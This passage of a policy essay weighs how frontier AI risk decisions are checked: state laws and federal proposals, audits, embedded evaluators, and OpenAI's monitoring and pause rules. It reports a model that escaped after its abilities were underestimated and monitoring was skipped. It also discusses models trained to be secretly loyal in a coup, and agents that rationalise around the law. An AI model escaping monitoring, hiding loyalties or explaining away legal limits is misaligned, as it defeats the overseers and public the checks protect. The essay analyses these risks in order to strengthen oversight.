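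OpenAI's promise to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the document for regulators, it commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI determines what is acceptable, though it must record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The wording of the regulators' document may limit what the Attorney General can enforce, because a judge would find it much harder to decide whether a risk was "acceptable" than whether a company had halted development.

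New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

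Members of Congress have made three broader proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a similar plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself.

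| Measure | Status | What it would take out of the company's hands |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Whether to publish a framework and report incidents, and what counts as catastrophic |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028 | Part of the checking, through a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | The final word on a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
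| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | The release decision, since an advanced model would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Some of the monitoring, through government evaluators inside companies, and possibly the pace of development |
| Amodei's plan | Outline for legislation | Some of the testing, and the final word on risky training |

Under publication laws, a company still judges its own model, but others can more easily notice a self-serving judgment. Audits let someone else check that judgment, usually after the model is in use. Directing and interpreting are separate at release only if someone outside the company can approve or block the model.

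Publishing a rule also helps only if the rule is clear. Everyone could read "halt further development" before August 2026 but still disagree about whether smaller training runs broke it. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company can rewrite the framework shortly before the audit and pass honestly. An audit would be more useful if the auditor could also report whether the company had weakened a requirement and which release followed the change.

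### Speed, expertise and the auditor's fee

A developer's staff know the most about a new model and can act fastest. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra within days of the test results and published it the next morning or soon after. A commission that met once a month would have been much slower, and it might have had to rely on the same staff to explain the results.

But the Hugging Face incident shows that expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment. OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it, according to its chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had used its estimate of the model's abilities to decide how closely to watch it, so a low estimate also reduced its chance of discovering the mistake. An outsider could have made the same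 error, but would have had less reason to save on monitoring. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.

OpenAI has since adopted a useful rule for urgent cases. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company still makes the decision, but staff are expected to stop when in doubt. An external regulator could similarly combine speed and independence by letting the company pause a model at once but requiring outside agreement before the company resumes it.

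The companies can disagree about how much caution is necessary. In the same month that OpenAI delayed Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ. But each company was judging its own case, so outsiders can't infer much about which models were safer from their different conclusions.

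Placing outside evaluators inside a company would reduce the trade-off between speed and independence. OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. These address real problems. For example, an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient. But the programme belongs to OpenAI, which can decline to invite the evaluators again.

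In Gujarat, auditors reported much more pollution after the plants they inspected stopped choosing and paying them. A similar reform for AI would let a regulator assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, while a second team repeated some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and most of them already work with the companies. Anthropic's arrangement only partly removes the company's control over who reviews it, because the Trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly but chooses among people Anthropic has proposed.

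Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their fees, but they would depend on the government. A regulator in the Commerce Department would belong to the executive branch, where Executive Order 14215 makes the President's interpretation of the law controlling. That dependence matters little if the danger is a company releasing a model too soon, but it matters more if the government wants to use the model itself.

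### Officials who can say no

Governments depend on many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building, but lawmakers still met and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

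Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. Someone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, but if AI systems could do their work, a leader would need only the systems' obedience. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of government, or a developer might train them to be secretly loyal to someone else without anyone noticing until it was too late. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts to check the models for hidden loyalties.

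According to the short-circuit argument, every official has to interpret the law before carrying out an order. A president can issue a controlling interpretation, but an official who finds it absurd can still delay applying it, leak it or resign. If the officials were AIs, the president's staff could add the interpretation to their system prompt, and every copy would immediately apply it.

Replacing officers with copies of one AI model also reduces the chance that somebody refuses. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 30 officers and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 comply is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 30 copies of a model with the same chance of refusing replace them, and the copies always decide alike, the chance that all 30 comply is 90%. Human officers are not fully independent, since they watch one another and fear the same punishments,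 so the difference would be smaller in practice. But if the model refuses, all 30 copies refuse, and the leader can't replace one of them with someone more willing.

Human officials are also an imperfect check. They can obstruct an elected government's lawful policies because they dislike them, and many have carried out terrible orders. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders and carried out lawful ones would be a better check than most bureaucracies, but it is difficult to build such a model and to decide who tells it what is lawful.

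### Whose law should an AI official follow?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for order them to. Within those limits, the agents would be loyal to those people. O'Keefe and colleagues fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that does whatever its employer wants. Earlier proposals for building law into machines usually involved translating statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

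One proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. Human officials obey the law partly because they fear prison, but software can't be imprisoned, so developers would have to build obedience to the law into AI agents beforehand. Punishing whoever gave an agent an illegal order might not be enough, because senior officials may have immunity or expect a pardon.

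The proposal works best when the law is clear. An agent that knows murder is a crime does not need to consult anybody before refusing to commit it. When the law is unclear, someone has to interpret it, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave much of this to further research.

If government lawyers supply the agent's interpretation of the law, the agent provides little protection in the cases that matter most. An interrogation agent that followed the Office of Legal Counsel in 2002 would have concluded that waterboarding Abu Zubaydah was lawful. If the developer supplies the interpretation, a private company decides which orders an elected government can carry out, and the government can look for another developer whose interpretation suits it better. The agent could also rely on its own judgment, but a model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to find reasons why the law doesn't apply.

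The best default is probably for the agent to follow binding court decisions and, where there are none, to predict what an independent court would hold. Lawyers already give much of their advice this way. In 2002, an agent could reasonably have predicted that a court would not define severe pain by analogy with a health insurance statute. But predictions fail when judges disagree. Before the California Court of Appeal decided Porter's case in 2025, an agent could have argued respectably either way about whether looking at a map on a phone counted as "operating" it.

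In such cases the agent needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, and the rule should depend on what happens if the agent is wrong. An agent that wrongly sends a driver a $158 ticket does limited harm, because the driver can appeal and get the money back. Before detaining someone, the agent should have to get approval from a person outside the chain of command. Police ask a judge for a warrant before most searches of a home, but in an emergency they may act first and justify the search in court afterwards. A government could require its AI agents to do the same, provided the judge received the evidence directly and not just the agent's summary.
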